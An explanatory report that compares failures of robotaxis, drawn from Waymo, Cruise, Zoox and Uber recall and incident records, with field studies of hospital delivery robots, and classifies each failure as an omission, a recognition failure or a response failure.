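A company that finds a safety defect in its cars must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if it fixes the defect with a software update to its own fleet. Waymo's filings cover school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), flooded roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Rivers and Claims Journal, 2026) covers the two recalls of November 2026. The table adds cases from Amazon's Zoox and from Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that gave up its robotaxi service in 2024.

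| Condition | Date of incidents | Operator | Vehicles recalled | Incidents | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine on a call | August 2023 | Cruise | None | 1 collision | Passenger injured | Fleet halved at the state's request |
| Person trapped under the car | October 2023 | Cruise | 950 | 1 | Serious injuries | Software update; state suspended permits |
| Pickup under tow at an angle | December 2023 | Waymo | 444 | 2 collisions | Minor damage | Software update |
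| Junctions, with the car crossing the centre line | August–December 2025 | Zoox | 332 | 62 | No collisions | Software update |
| Stopped school bus | September–November 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | 12 citations | No collisions | Software update; federal review of it now open |
| Flooded road | April 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | 1 | Nobody aboard | Driving restricted by weather and place |
| Freeway construction zone | April–May 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | 13 | None reported | Software update; better information on closures |
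| Closed freeway lane | October–November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | 11 | None | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| Police directing traffic | Before November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | 1 collision | Injuries not stated | Software update |

The number of vehicles recalled reflects how many cars ran the software, so it is a poor measure of a fault's severity. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after one of them drove into a flood. Most of the entries in the table are Waymo's, partly because it has by far the largest American fleet.

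### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Before the November halt, Waymo ran on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A car at 105 km/h covers 100 metres in 3.4 seconds, against nine seconds at 40 km/h, so the software has much less time to interpret a line of cones on a freeway. Stopping in a live lane is also far more dangerous there. Freeways do lack crossings, cyclists and parked vans, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that people had expected them to be the easiest roads for automated cars.

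The problem began in Phoenix on 11 April, when a Waymo car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more such events occurred on 19 April, and an internal safety committee began reviewing them the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and on 8 June decided to issue a recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also arranged to identify planned closures better and to give remote assistance a larger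 role if a car did enter a construction zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every affected car had the update by 29 June. The return was evidently gradual, since a month later *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as just beginning.

The failures came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the last three, the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back freeway traffic.

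California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. A spokesperson for the Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the new incidents had happened despite the restrictions and repairs made after the 18 May incidents. The ban stands until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. By 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide, and on 19 November it filed the two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November its cars were still off the freeways while it worked on a repair.

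It is hard to tell how much the June update helped, because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in the periods before and after it. There were 13 entries within 38 days in spring and 11 within 40 days in autumn, so road crews were exposed to nearly as many after the update as before. The rate per mile may have fallen considerably if the cars were driving many more freeway miles by autumn.

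The entries also came in clusters. The 13 in spring happened on only three dates, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. Similarly, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling it backwards at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted where it would go. Robotaxis are probably more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes at a badly marked closure.

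### Recognition or response

By the autumn of 2026, a closed lane was a listed condition. The standard tree of attributes includes roadworks, and Waymo had already recalled its cars over them once. The failure must have come later, when the car either missed the closure or handled it wrongly.

In June, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars entered construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a response failure and the second a recognition failure. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentioned only the recognition failure, which makes the cause sound more settled than it was.

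The Phoenix cases look like recognition failures, since the cars failed to recognise the ramp-closure signs, according to Waymo's own chronology. The Bay Area cases are less clear. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of those cars, described it as "freaking out" near a merge. If the car was avoiding merging traffic, the closed lane may have been the only empty space. But a car that had failed to interpret the cones would have moved into the same space. Only someone with the logs could tell whether the software had identified the closure before the car crossed the line.

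Waymo's repair also doesn't establish whether the fault lay in recognition or priorities, because the company changed both. In November it said the remaining defect was that a car may enter a closed lane *and continue driving in it*. By then the car has usually been passing cones for several seconds, perhaps with machinery ahead. It may still not have recognised the closure, or it may have had no good way out. Rejoining fast traffic through a gap in the cones is risky, and so is stopping where lorries come and go. Engineers who list construction zones as a condition also need to decide what the car should do once it is inside one.

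The car that tried to pass the police is a different case. On California freeways, officers sometimes run a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes and holds traffic behind it while crews clear debris or a crash. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls not knowing what this was at first, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway. The Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked the shoulder too. Its designers may never have listed traffic breaks, which would make this an omission. Or they may have listed them, but the software may have mistaken the weaving patrol car for a slow vehicle to overtake.

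### Officers who direct traffic

Waymo's second recall in November concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

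The car had recognised the officer and, at first, responded correctly. It apparently lacked a rule that an instruction still applies when the person who gave it disappears behind a van. This is partly a recognition failure, because the car lost track of the officer, and partly a response failure, because it then treated the junction as if nobody were in charge. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it could see and obey an officer.

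A rule that the last instruction always stands would not work either, because the car would keep waiting after the officers had left. Hogan adds that an officer may direct the car onto a highway where it is not allowed to go, and obeying would take it outside its ODD.

### A flooded road

A robotaxi cannot see how deep standing water is. On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to drive through. It slowed down but kept going.

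Waymo described the defect to NHTSA as slowing, but not stopping, for water that might be too deep on faster roads. That makes it a response failure, since the car had identified the danger correctly. The uncertain depth is a partial excuse, because cars often drive through shallow water, and one that stopped for every large puddle on a fast road would risk being hit from behind. The software still needed a better response to water of uncertain depth than driving into it slowly.

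The company changed the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. This is crude because it also keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry, but it does not rely on the car to judge water depth. Waymo's freeway halt in November took the same approach on a larger scale.

### School buses in Austin

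American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In its first investigation, NHTSA (2025) described a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off.

The cause was a conflict between two sensible aims, waiting for school buses and not blocking them. Waymo's software already had a rule to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, but the rule did not cause this error until a release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car to make room.

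The bus was a listed condition and the car had usually begun to stop for it, so this was a response failure, the kind STPA is designed to anticipate. An update had also made the cars worse at something they had previously handled.

NHTSA received reports of 12 citations linked to this fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A small test fleet could easily have missed the fault. The fault probably occurred more often than the citations suggest, since a citation requires someone to record the car, and Austin's buses happen to carry cameras.

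Waymo installed a software fix for illegally passing school buses across its fleet between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reported that five of the Austin violations happened in November, after software updates had begun, and that another happened on 1 December. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service around schools at the relevant hours. The company declined because it believed its update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

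The district also helped Waymo train its cars to deal with school buses, but the violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that by 23 January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, had opened an inquiry.

One of the later cases suggests why training on buses might not be enough. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a school bus on East Oltorf Street just before eight in the morning on 12 January. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No",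 and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

The November software repair could not have prevented this, because it dealt with a car that moved off for the wrong reason. Here the car had low confidence in what it detected and acted cautiously until a person made the recognition error and gave it a wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo considered how often they do so when it decided on the recall.

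In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the review covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo said the update was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Both can be true if later changes fixed what the first update had missed. The summer holidays explain some of the months without citations, but not September and October.

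### Emergency scenes and two older cases

Self-driving cars have got in the way of firefighters. San Francisco officials told a state regulator that a Cruise car ran over a hose in use at a fire in June 2022. In January 2023, another Cruise car approached hoses at a fire, and firefighters could not stop it until they broke its front window. In August 2023, a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was on a call. The state then asked the company to halve its fleet.

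Two older cases did more harm than anything in the recent recalls. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

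In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. Pulling out of traffic is usually a sound way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the car dragged the woman about six metres and made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

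### Sorting the cases

The table sorts these cases by the way in which the prediction failed, as far as public evidence allows.

| Case | Most likely failure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Omission, then recognition | Little; the NTSB had the design documents and logs |
| Cruise, fire hoses, 2022–23 | Unknown | Whether the cars detected the hoses |
| Cruise, fire engine, 2023 | Unknown | When the car identified the fire engine, and whether it could have stopped |
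| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | Recognition, then response | Whether the designers had considered a person under the car |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Recognition | Whether the designers had considered a vehicle towed at that angle |
| Zoox, centre line, 2025 | Response | Why the software chose those paths |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Response | Whether every violation had the same cause |
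| Waymo, school bus, 12 January 2026 | Recognition, by a person | Why the agent answered "No" |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | None established | Whether the car should already have been driving more slowly |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramp closures, 2026 | Recognition | Whether the cars failed to see the signs or to interpret them |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Recognition or response | Which one, or both |
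| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Recognition or response | Why the June repair was not enough |
| Waymo, traffic break, 2026 | Unknown, possibly omission | Whether traffic breaks were on the list |
| Waymo, hidden officer, 2026 | Recognition, then response | How long the officer was out of view |
| Waymo, flood, 2026 | Response | How deep the software judged the water to be |

Only the Uber case contains a clear omission. The others mostly involve conditions that any engineer would put on a first list, such as roadworks, school buses, floods and police. In those cases, more specific entries, such as "officer hidden for a few seconds" or "school bus that appears to be waiting for the car", would have helped more than additional ones.

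The public record probably understates omissions, however. Regulators and companies notice a condition when it recurs or hurts someone, but a strange event that happens once and does no harm seldom leads to a recall. Companies also describe defects by what the software did, and they have little reason to volunteer that they failed to anticipate a condition. Tesla disclosed even less in the crash data that NHTSA published in 2025. It withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not classify them.

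## What goes wrong with hospital delivery robots

The American road-safety regulator keeps a public register of failures for robotaxis, but no American authority appears to keep one for hospital delivery robots. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of harm from medical devices, but a cart that moves linen is probably not a medical device. The FDA also has no formal definition of a robot, according to *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026).

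Without a register, nobody can rank the failures by how often they happen, because very few sources give both the number of failures and the number of deliveries. Outsiders can still see which problems come up at several unrelated sites and judge how much harm each could do.

### Successes, complaints and fieldwork

Robot makers and the hospitals that use their robots mostly count successes. Diligent Robotics says its Moxi robots have completed over 1.3 million tasks, according to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, but that total does not show how many other tasks failed. In October 2026, PYMNTS reported that HCA Florida JFK Hospital had started using Relay Robotics machines to carry specimens, medicines and equipment, and that Hancock Health in Indiana had extended its specimen robots to an outpatient site. Hospitals evidently still want these robots, but new deployments are weak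 evidence of how often the robots get stuck.

Figures for time saved also need checking. Six robots began work in two Moscow hospitals in March 2026. In three months they made 4,590 successful deliveries and saved staff nearly 3,000 hours, according to *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026), published by the city's news agency, Агентство городских новостей «Москва». That is about 39 minutes per delivery. But the robots drove only 2,042 km, or about 445 metres per delivery, which a person can walk in roughly six minutes. Waiting for lifts and queueing at the laboratory may explain some of the difference, but the estimate of time saved looks high.

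Staff accounts are more negative. Proof News interviewed nurses at two hospitals near Seattle that had stopped using Moxi. It also cites Stephanie Jesso of Binghamton University, who found Reddit posts by 19 people with direct experience of the robot. All the posts were negative, but few people post about deliveries that arrive on time, so complaints are probably overrepresented. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi, and five confirmed that they still used it. The other nine did not reply, so it is unknown how many hospitals have stopped using it.

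The best evidence on causes comes from field studies, in which researchers watch the robots at work and interview both people who like them and people who don't. These studies cover few hospitals. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of hospital staff and robots of all kinds, including surgical ones, and found that most of the barriers arose from how the hospital was organised.

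### Doors, lifts and lost position

The most useful failure counts come from a research robot in Germany. Schulze and colleagues (*On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*) fitted a robot with an arm to turn door handles and press lift buttons. They sent it on 119 transport and messaging runs in a care home and a university office building, with a supervisor who noted anything unusual and rescued the robot when necessary.

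| | Care home | Office building |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 70 of 79 (88.6%) | 32 of 40 (80.0%) |
| Completed lift rides | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 22 of 25 (88.0%) |
| Doors opened | 109 of 115 (94.8%) | 37 of 42 (88.1%) |

Nine runs failed in the care home, where three lift rides and six doors failed. Eight runs failed in the office building, where three lift rides and five doors failed. The totals match in both buildings, so apparently no run failed in a corridor alone.

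When a robot fails at a door or lift, the cause could be in the corridor leading to it. The robot estimates its position by matching laser scans to a map, and scans of a long, plain corridor look much the same along its whole length. If the estimate is wrong, the robot looks for the lift door in the wrong place. Twice in the office building, the robot failed to register that the lift had opened and kept calling the lift until a person intervened. The care home had shorter corridors and more corners, which made the robot's position easier to estimate. With so few runs, though, the difference in success between the two buildings could be due to chance.

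When the robot misread the position of the buttons in the care home's lift, it sometimes updated its estimated position to a point inside a wall. The software then treated this as a collision and would not let the robot move. The robot could not correct the error without moving to take new measurements, so only a person could free it.

Lifts are hard for a robot even when it can locate itself. In these trials the doors stayed open for only six seconds, and mirrors and shiny surfaces interfered with the depth cameras. The robot also could not get through self-closing doors, which include many hospital fire doors, because it had to let go of the handle partway.

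Nurses near Seattle described similar trouble with Moxi, a commercial robot made by Diligent. At the peak of its trial, MultiCare had 14 Moxi robots at five of its 13 hospitals in Washington state. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup, told Proof News that Moxi often got lost, asked for help with lift buttons, and went back and forth between lifts without choosing one. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, replied that the early work with MultiCare had helped the company "refine elevator integration". Diligent had reported more than 100,000 autonomous lift rides in 2024, but that figure counts only completed rides, so many others could have failed.

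More recent laboratory work suggests that doorways remain difficult when people are involved. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) reports 75 trials with a real robot. The robot got through an unobstructed doorway in 15 of 15 trials, a doorway with a person in the way in 14 of 15, and a doorway where it needed assistance in 13 of 15. When it had to pick up a water bottle or a torch first, it succeeded in 26 of 30. Even the perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 82% would have a 5% chance of getting through 15 times in a row.

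### Five steps at 99 per cent

A delivery succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a robot has to leave the pharmacy, follow a corridor, take a lift, enter a ward and hand over its load, and that it completes each step 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of completing the mission is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

or 95.1%. A hospital that runs 100 missions a day would need about five rescues a day. On roughly one day in eight it would need eight or more. To get down to one rescue a day, the robot would have to complete each step 99.8% of the time.

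Letting the robot try again helps with only some faults. If each attempt at a door succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts bring the success rate to 99.9%. Schulze's robot retried doors, and each new attempt on a handle took at least 20 seconds. But if the door is locked or the robot's position estimate is wrong, the second and third attempts will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

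Aethon monitors its TUGs and can carry out some rescues remotely, but a robot wedged behind a trolley needs someone on the spot. That is usually whoever is nearest, often a person with other work to do. Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of California San Diego, told Proof News that health workers end up babysitting robots, charging their batteries and freeing them when they get stuck. At Good Samaritan, according to Lapkin, Moxi eventually needed a handler to walk with it, so it no longer saved staff the trip.

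A robot that breaks down completely needs a technician. Beth Ripley, who leads innovation at the Veterans Health Administration, said in November 2026 that robots can sit idle in rural hospitals because "there's no one to come and fix them". Health Data Management's *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots* (2026) reports that Ripley wants developers to design robots that a hospital's own equipment engineers can maintain. A city hospital near a repair depot could use the same robot for years without running into this problem.

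In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated the work that robots create for staff, using 33,079 transport requests recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. They assumed that 98% of robot missions succeed and that recovery from a failure takes 12 minutes on average. They state that neither figure comes from robot data.

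The assumed success rate may be too high for some robots. The Freiburg routes average 1.21 lift rides each. At the care-home robot's success rate of 93.2% per ride, about 8% of missions would fail in the lift alone. Robots that call lifts by radio should do better than a robot that must find and press the buttons, but their makers have not published comparable rates.

The simulated robots did not help, even with 98% reliability. In the main comparison, adding two robots to a team of human transporters raised the share of late or incomplete deliveries from 6.60% to 6.98% overall, and from 3.79% to 4.62% for urgent deliveries. The robots also took up 56 minutes of staff time per 100 beds per day.

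Rescues accounted for little of that time. At 100 missions a day, rescuing the robot after two failures would take about 24 minutes. Loading, receiving and coordinating the 100 missions would take about six and a half hours if they all carried specimens, although deliveries by a human courier also require some of that time at each end. These results depend heavily on assumptions about staffing and urgency, and the increases in lateness are small, but they show how a robot can complete nearly all its missions without giving staff more free time.

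### Crowded corridors

*How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) examines two robots in the basement of a medium-sized Danish hospital. The hospital installed them in 2016 to spare its kitchen staff from hauling heavy carts. The fieldwork took place in May 2020, so it recorded problems from about four years into the robots' use. It combined 26 staff interviews, 16 of them with kitchen staff, with observation of the robots and tours on which kitchen staff explained their routines.

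The basement corridors were narrow and busy, with one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks. Nobody had formally assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the robots' developers then painted robot lanes at the junctions to show people where the robots would go. The robots often left these lanes to get around people, trucks and things on the floor, and frequently drove down the middle of the corridor.

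The robots stopped when anything came too close. Staff left boxes and containers in the corridors without realising that this could halt a delivery. A robot that could not get around a box waited for it to be moved, sometimes until its battery ran down. The robot had detected the obstacle and avoided hitting it, as a safety engineer would want, but nothing in its planned response would get the box moved.

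Crowding also caused trouble in an earlier American study. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) compared how different units of one hospital used the same kind of autonomous delivery robot, made by Aethon according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. In the medical units, heavy traffic and clutter in the robot's path led to breakdowns. The staff there came to resent it, while the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made it part of their routine.

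### Nobody free to load or unload

Those units differed in more than clutter. Mutlu and Forlizzi also found that the medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) explains how this worked on a cancer unit, where staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating theatre. The robot came at fixed hours, and the linen did not move unless somebody was there to load it.

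On the post-natal unit, emergencies were rarer and a support worker was always available to load the robot. Both units used the same technology, and a survey of their doors and floors might have shown little difference. The important condition was whether someone on the unit had both the job of loading the robot and the time to do it.

A delivery robot can reach the ward with its load and still fail to deliver the medicine, because somebody has to open the drawer before the patient can receive it. An engineer who tests only the journey will record this as a success. The TUGs at Mercy Hospital Jefferson have a ten-minute limit, so they don't wait indefinitely for someone to open the drawer. But if nobody opens it in that time, the robot leaves with the medicine still inside.

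### Staff who work around the robot

People change how they work when they cannot rely on a robot. In the Danish basement, eight of the 16 kitchen staff did jobs that the robots were supposed to do. They could see on a tablet where a robot was, but not what it was doing or whether it had a problem. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the staff had become caretakers for machines that were meant to relieve them.

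The porters had more reason to object, because the robots slowed them down in the narrow corridors and did none of their work. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff then lost the deliveries and often could not tell whether a robot had broken down or a colleague had stopped it. An engineer who asked only the future users about their needs would have interviewed the kitchen staff but not the porters.

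Nurses at Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi for the loads that mattered most. Lapkin said she and her colleagues did not send blood samples with it because they feared the samples would arrive too late to use. Staff would then have had to draw the blood again, delaying care for critically ill patients. One nurse said the staff used Moxi most often to send sweets to other floors. The hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for small items, but Thomaz said Moxi serves a different need because it can carry bulkier loads and make several stops.

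The robot also arrived at a bad time, during contract negotiations in which nurses were asking for more staff to cover their breaks. Ruth Gelbach, another nurse there, took it as a sign that management would rather pay for robots than for nurses. Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024, and Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, did the same in August 2025. Tacoma's managers told staff that use of the robots "was not extensive". A robot's log may not show whether staff rarely used it because they didn't trust it or because they didn't need it.

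### Where the robots fitted in

A second Danish hospital had a better experience. *Understanding human-robot teamwork in the wild* (Eriksen and Bodenhagen, 2023) studied mobile robots that ran courier errands for the hospital's laboratory technicians. The robots had simple, well-defined tasks, and the building suited them. The hospital's technical manager was clearly responsible for the robots and dealt with problems at once. But the technicians depended heavily on the manager, so the arrangement might fail if the manager took a long holiday or resigned.

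Eriksen and Tornbjerg are the same researcher, which makes the two hospitals easier to compare, but the comparison rests largely on one person's fieldwork. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on three Danish hospitals, again reports unrealistic expectations and extra work for staff, and recommends dedicated support personnel.

Staff can also grow used to a robot over the years. Søraa and Fostervold's 2021 study of St Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, calls this process "domestication". The study, one of the 40 that Rasmussen and colleagues reviewed, used interviews and observation to examine how cleaners, nurses and doctors lived with the hospital's automated carts. The Catholic Health Association reported that by 2023 co-workers at Mercy in Missouri had become accustomed to the TUGs, and the company had begun to extend them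 to seven more hospitals.

The organisers of the Moscow trial seem to have planned for some of these problems. They chose the routes and loading points, trained the staff and arranged continuous technical support, according to *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам*, from the same news agency. After feedback from staff, they were also simplifying the log-in and making it easier to see the status of each delivery, information the Danish kitchen staff had lacked.

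A trial at one hospital may still be of little help in predicting how a robot will work at the next. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think a trial in the Danish basement might have revealed its problems before the full installation. Ripley agrees that hospitals should use trials to find such problems, but warns that the conditions that made a robot work at one site may not exist at another. The next hospital may have fewer staff, or nobody like the Danish technical manager.

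### Delay, obstruction and injury

Most of these failures cause delay. Linen arrives late, a box blocks a cart of cutlery, or a porter follows a slow robot down a corridor. These delays aren't dangerous on their own, but Proof News and the Danish studies suggest that repeated delay makes staff give up on a robot.

Some failures can obstruct care. If a robot gets lost with a blood sample, a nurse may have to draw another. None of these studies reports a robot delaying a bed or a resuscitation team, but even a robot that works properly takes up lift space. Schulze's robot asked people to let it ride alone, and its lift rides took between two and three minutes on average, including the wait. In Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, even without robots, six passenger requests an hour for the shared lifts raised late deliveries from 6.5% to 14.8%, so a busy hospital may have little lift capacity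 to spare.

A few failures could injure someone. At Tacoma General, a nurse was riding in a lift when Moxi rolled in and wedged her into a corner, according to a colleague. She could not get out until the robot left at its own floor. A frail patient in her place might have fallen. None of these studies or staff accounts reports an injury, but none of the researchers set out to count injuries. Security researchers have also found flaws that could have let an intruder take control of hospital robots.

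The table sorts the main cases by the way in which the prediction failed, as far as an outsider can judge.

| What happened | Where | Most likely failure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kept calling a lift that had already opened | German office building | Recognition | Delay |
| Robot stopped because it placed itself inside a wall | German care home | Recognition | Delay; blocked lift |
| Robot got lost between floors | Good Samaritan | Recognition | Late blood samples |
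| Robot wedged a nurse into the corner of a lift | Tacoma General | Recognition or response | Injury |
| Robot waited behind a box until its battery ran down | Danish basement | Response | Delay; blocked corridor |
| Robot left its painted lane | Danish basement | Response | Delay to other traffic |
| Nobody was free to load the robot | American cancer unit | Omission | Delay |
| Porters switched robots off or locked them away | Danish basement | Omission | Lost deliveries |
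| Nobody could repair the robot | Rural American hospitals | Omission | Robot out of use |

The hospital omissions all involve people and their work. Only one of the robotaxi cases was a clear omission. The difference is partly because field researchers ask staff what nobody had planned for, whereas a recall report describes what the software did. Some of the hospital omissions may also really be response failures. For example, Aethon must have considered absent staff by the time it gave the TUG a time limit, but having the robot leave with the medicine may be the wrong response.

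### Work routines as operating conditions

Shift patterns, interruptions and habits are operating conditions too, but a building survey records few of them. The table pairs some things a surveyor would record with the routines that determined, or could determine, whether the robot's delivery succeeded.

| What the survey records | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Clear width of the corridor | Staff leave boxes there while they unload |
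| Position of the charging point | People park equipment in front of it |
| Lifts that the robot may use | Nurses need the same lifts for urgent trips |
| Delivery point on the ward | The person who unloads may be in the operating theatre |
| Other traffic on the route | Porters lose time to the robot and gain nothing from it |
| Wireless coverage | Nobody on the night shift has the job of answering a call for help |

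The second row comes from Good Samaritan, where Lapkin said that Moxi spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. The last row is an invented example, but an engineer could check it with one phone call to the ward.

Hospitals' own tests can have the same gap. One large hospital system built an obstacle course of everything it feared a robot could not handle. According to *Relay Robotics successfully navigates hospital obstacle course* (2024), an article by Relay Robotics in The Robot Report, the company's robot completed the course within two and a half hours of leaving its box. It passed a moving wheelchair in a narrow corridor, climbed steep ramps, drove over cords and squeezed through a doorway 81 cm wide. These tests are sensible, and a simpler robot would fail some of them. But none of the challenges Relay lists involved a nurse too busy to unload the robot or a porter who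 wanted it gone.

An engineer could write a routine into the ODD as a condition, for example "allow deliveries to the cancer unit only when a named person on the shift is free to unload". But somebody on the ward would then also have to keep the robot updated, and on a bad day they would probably drop that task first.

Routines also include work that nobody describes as part of the job. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, told Proof News that a nurse walking down a hallway may see a patient struggling, hear someone gasp or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor. A robot that takes over the nurse's deliveries does not also watch for patients in trouble. Delivery records would not show this loss, because the medicine would still arrive.

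The best way to find such problems is to watch people work. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, an engineer spent 53 hours over 16 sessions observing nursing staff at a large New England hospital. The research team identified 78 barriers to robots and other technology. Some were physical, but others included unreturned equipment, different names for the same thing, missed lunch breaks and machines that work at a different pace from the staff. The team kept observing until new sessions revealed no new barriers, but every session took place during the day shift. A robot that also runs at night would work around fewer staff and different routines, so someone would need to observe the night shift too.

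## Why the list stays incomplete

Most of the failures on roads and in hospitals involved conditions that someone could have listed beforehand, such as a closed lane or a busy nurse. Marron and colleagues make the larger claim that a machine will always meet some conditions its engineers did not predict. They give five separate reasons, which don't apply equally to both machines.

### New inventions and unlikely events

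People keep inventing things after a machine enters service. Anyone can bring a new kind of scooter, trailer or delivery robot onto a street without telling the robotaxi company. A hospital acquires new things more slowly, and its purchasing department knows about most of them before they arrive. But hospital robots can stay in service for a long time. *An automated box on wheels*, from Norwegian SciTech News, reports that St Olavs Hospital in Trondheim brought in 21 transport robots in 2006 and was still using them about 15 years later. The robots' designers could hardly have listed visitors who watch videos on their phones as they walk.

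Marron and colleagues add that updates may not exist, or that owners may not install them. Waymo can update its whole fleet within weeks, while a hospital may own a robot that its maker no longer supports. New inventions therefore reach the robotaxi sooner, but the hospital robot may go longer without an update.

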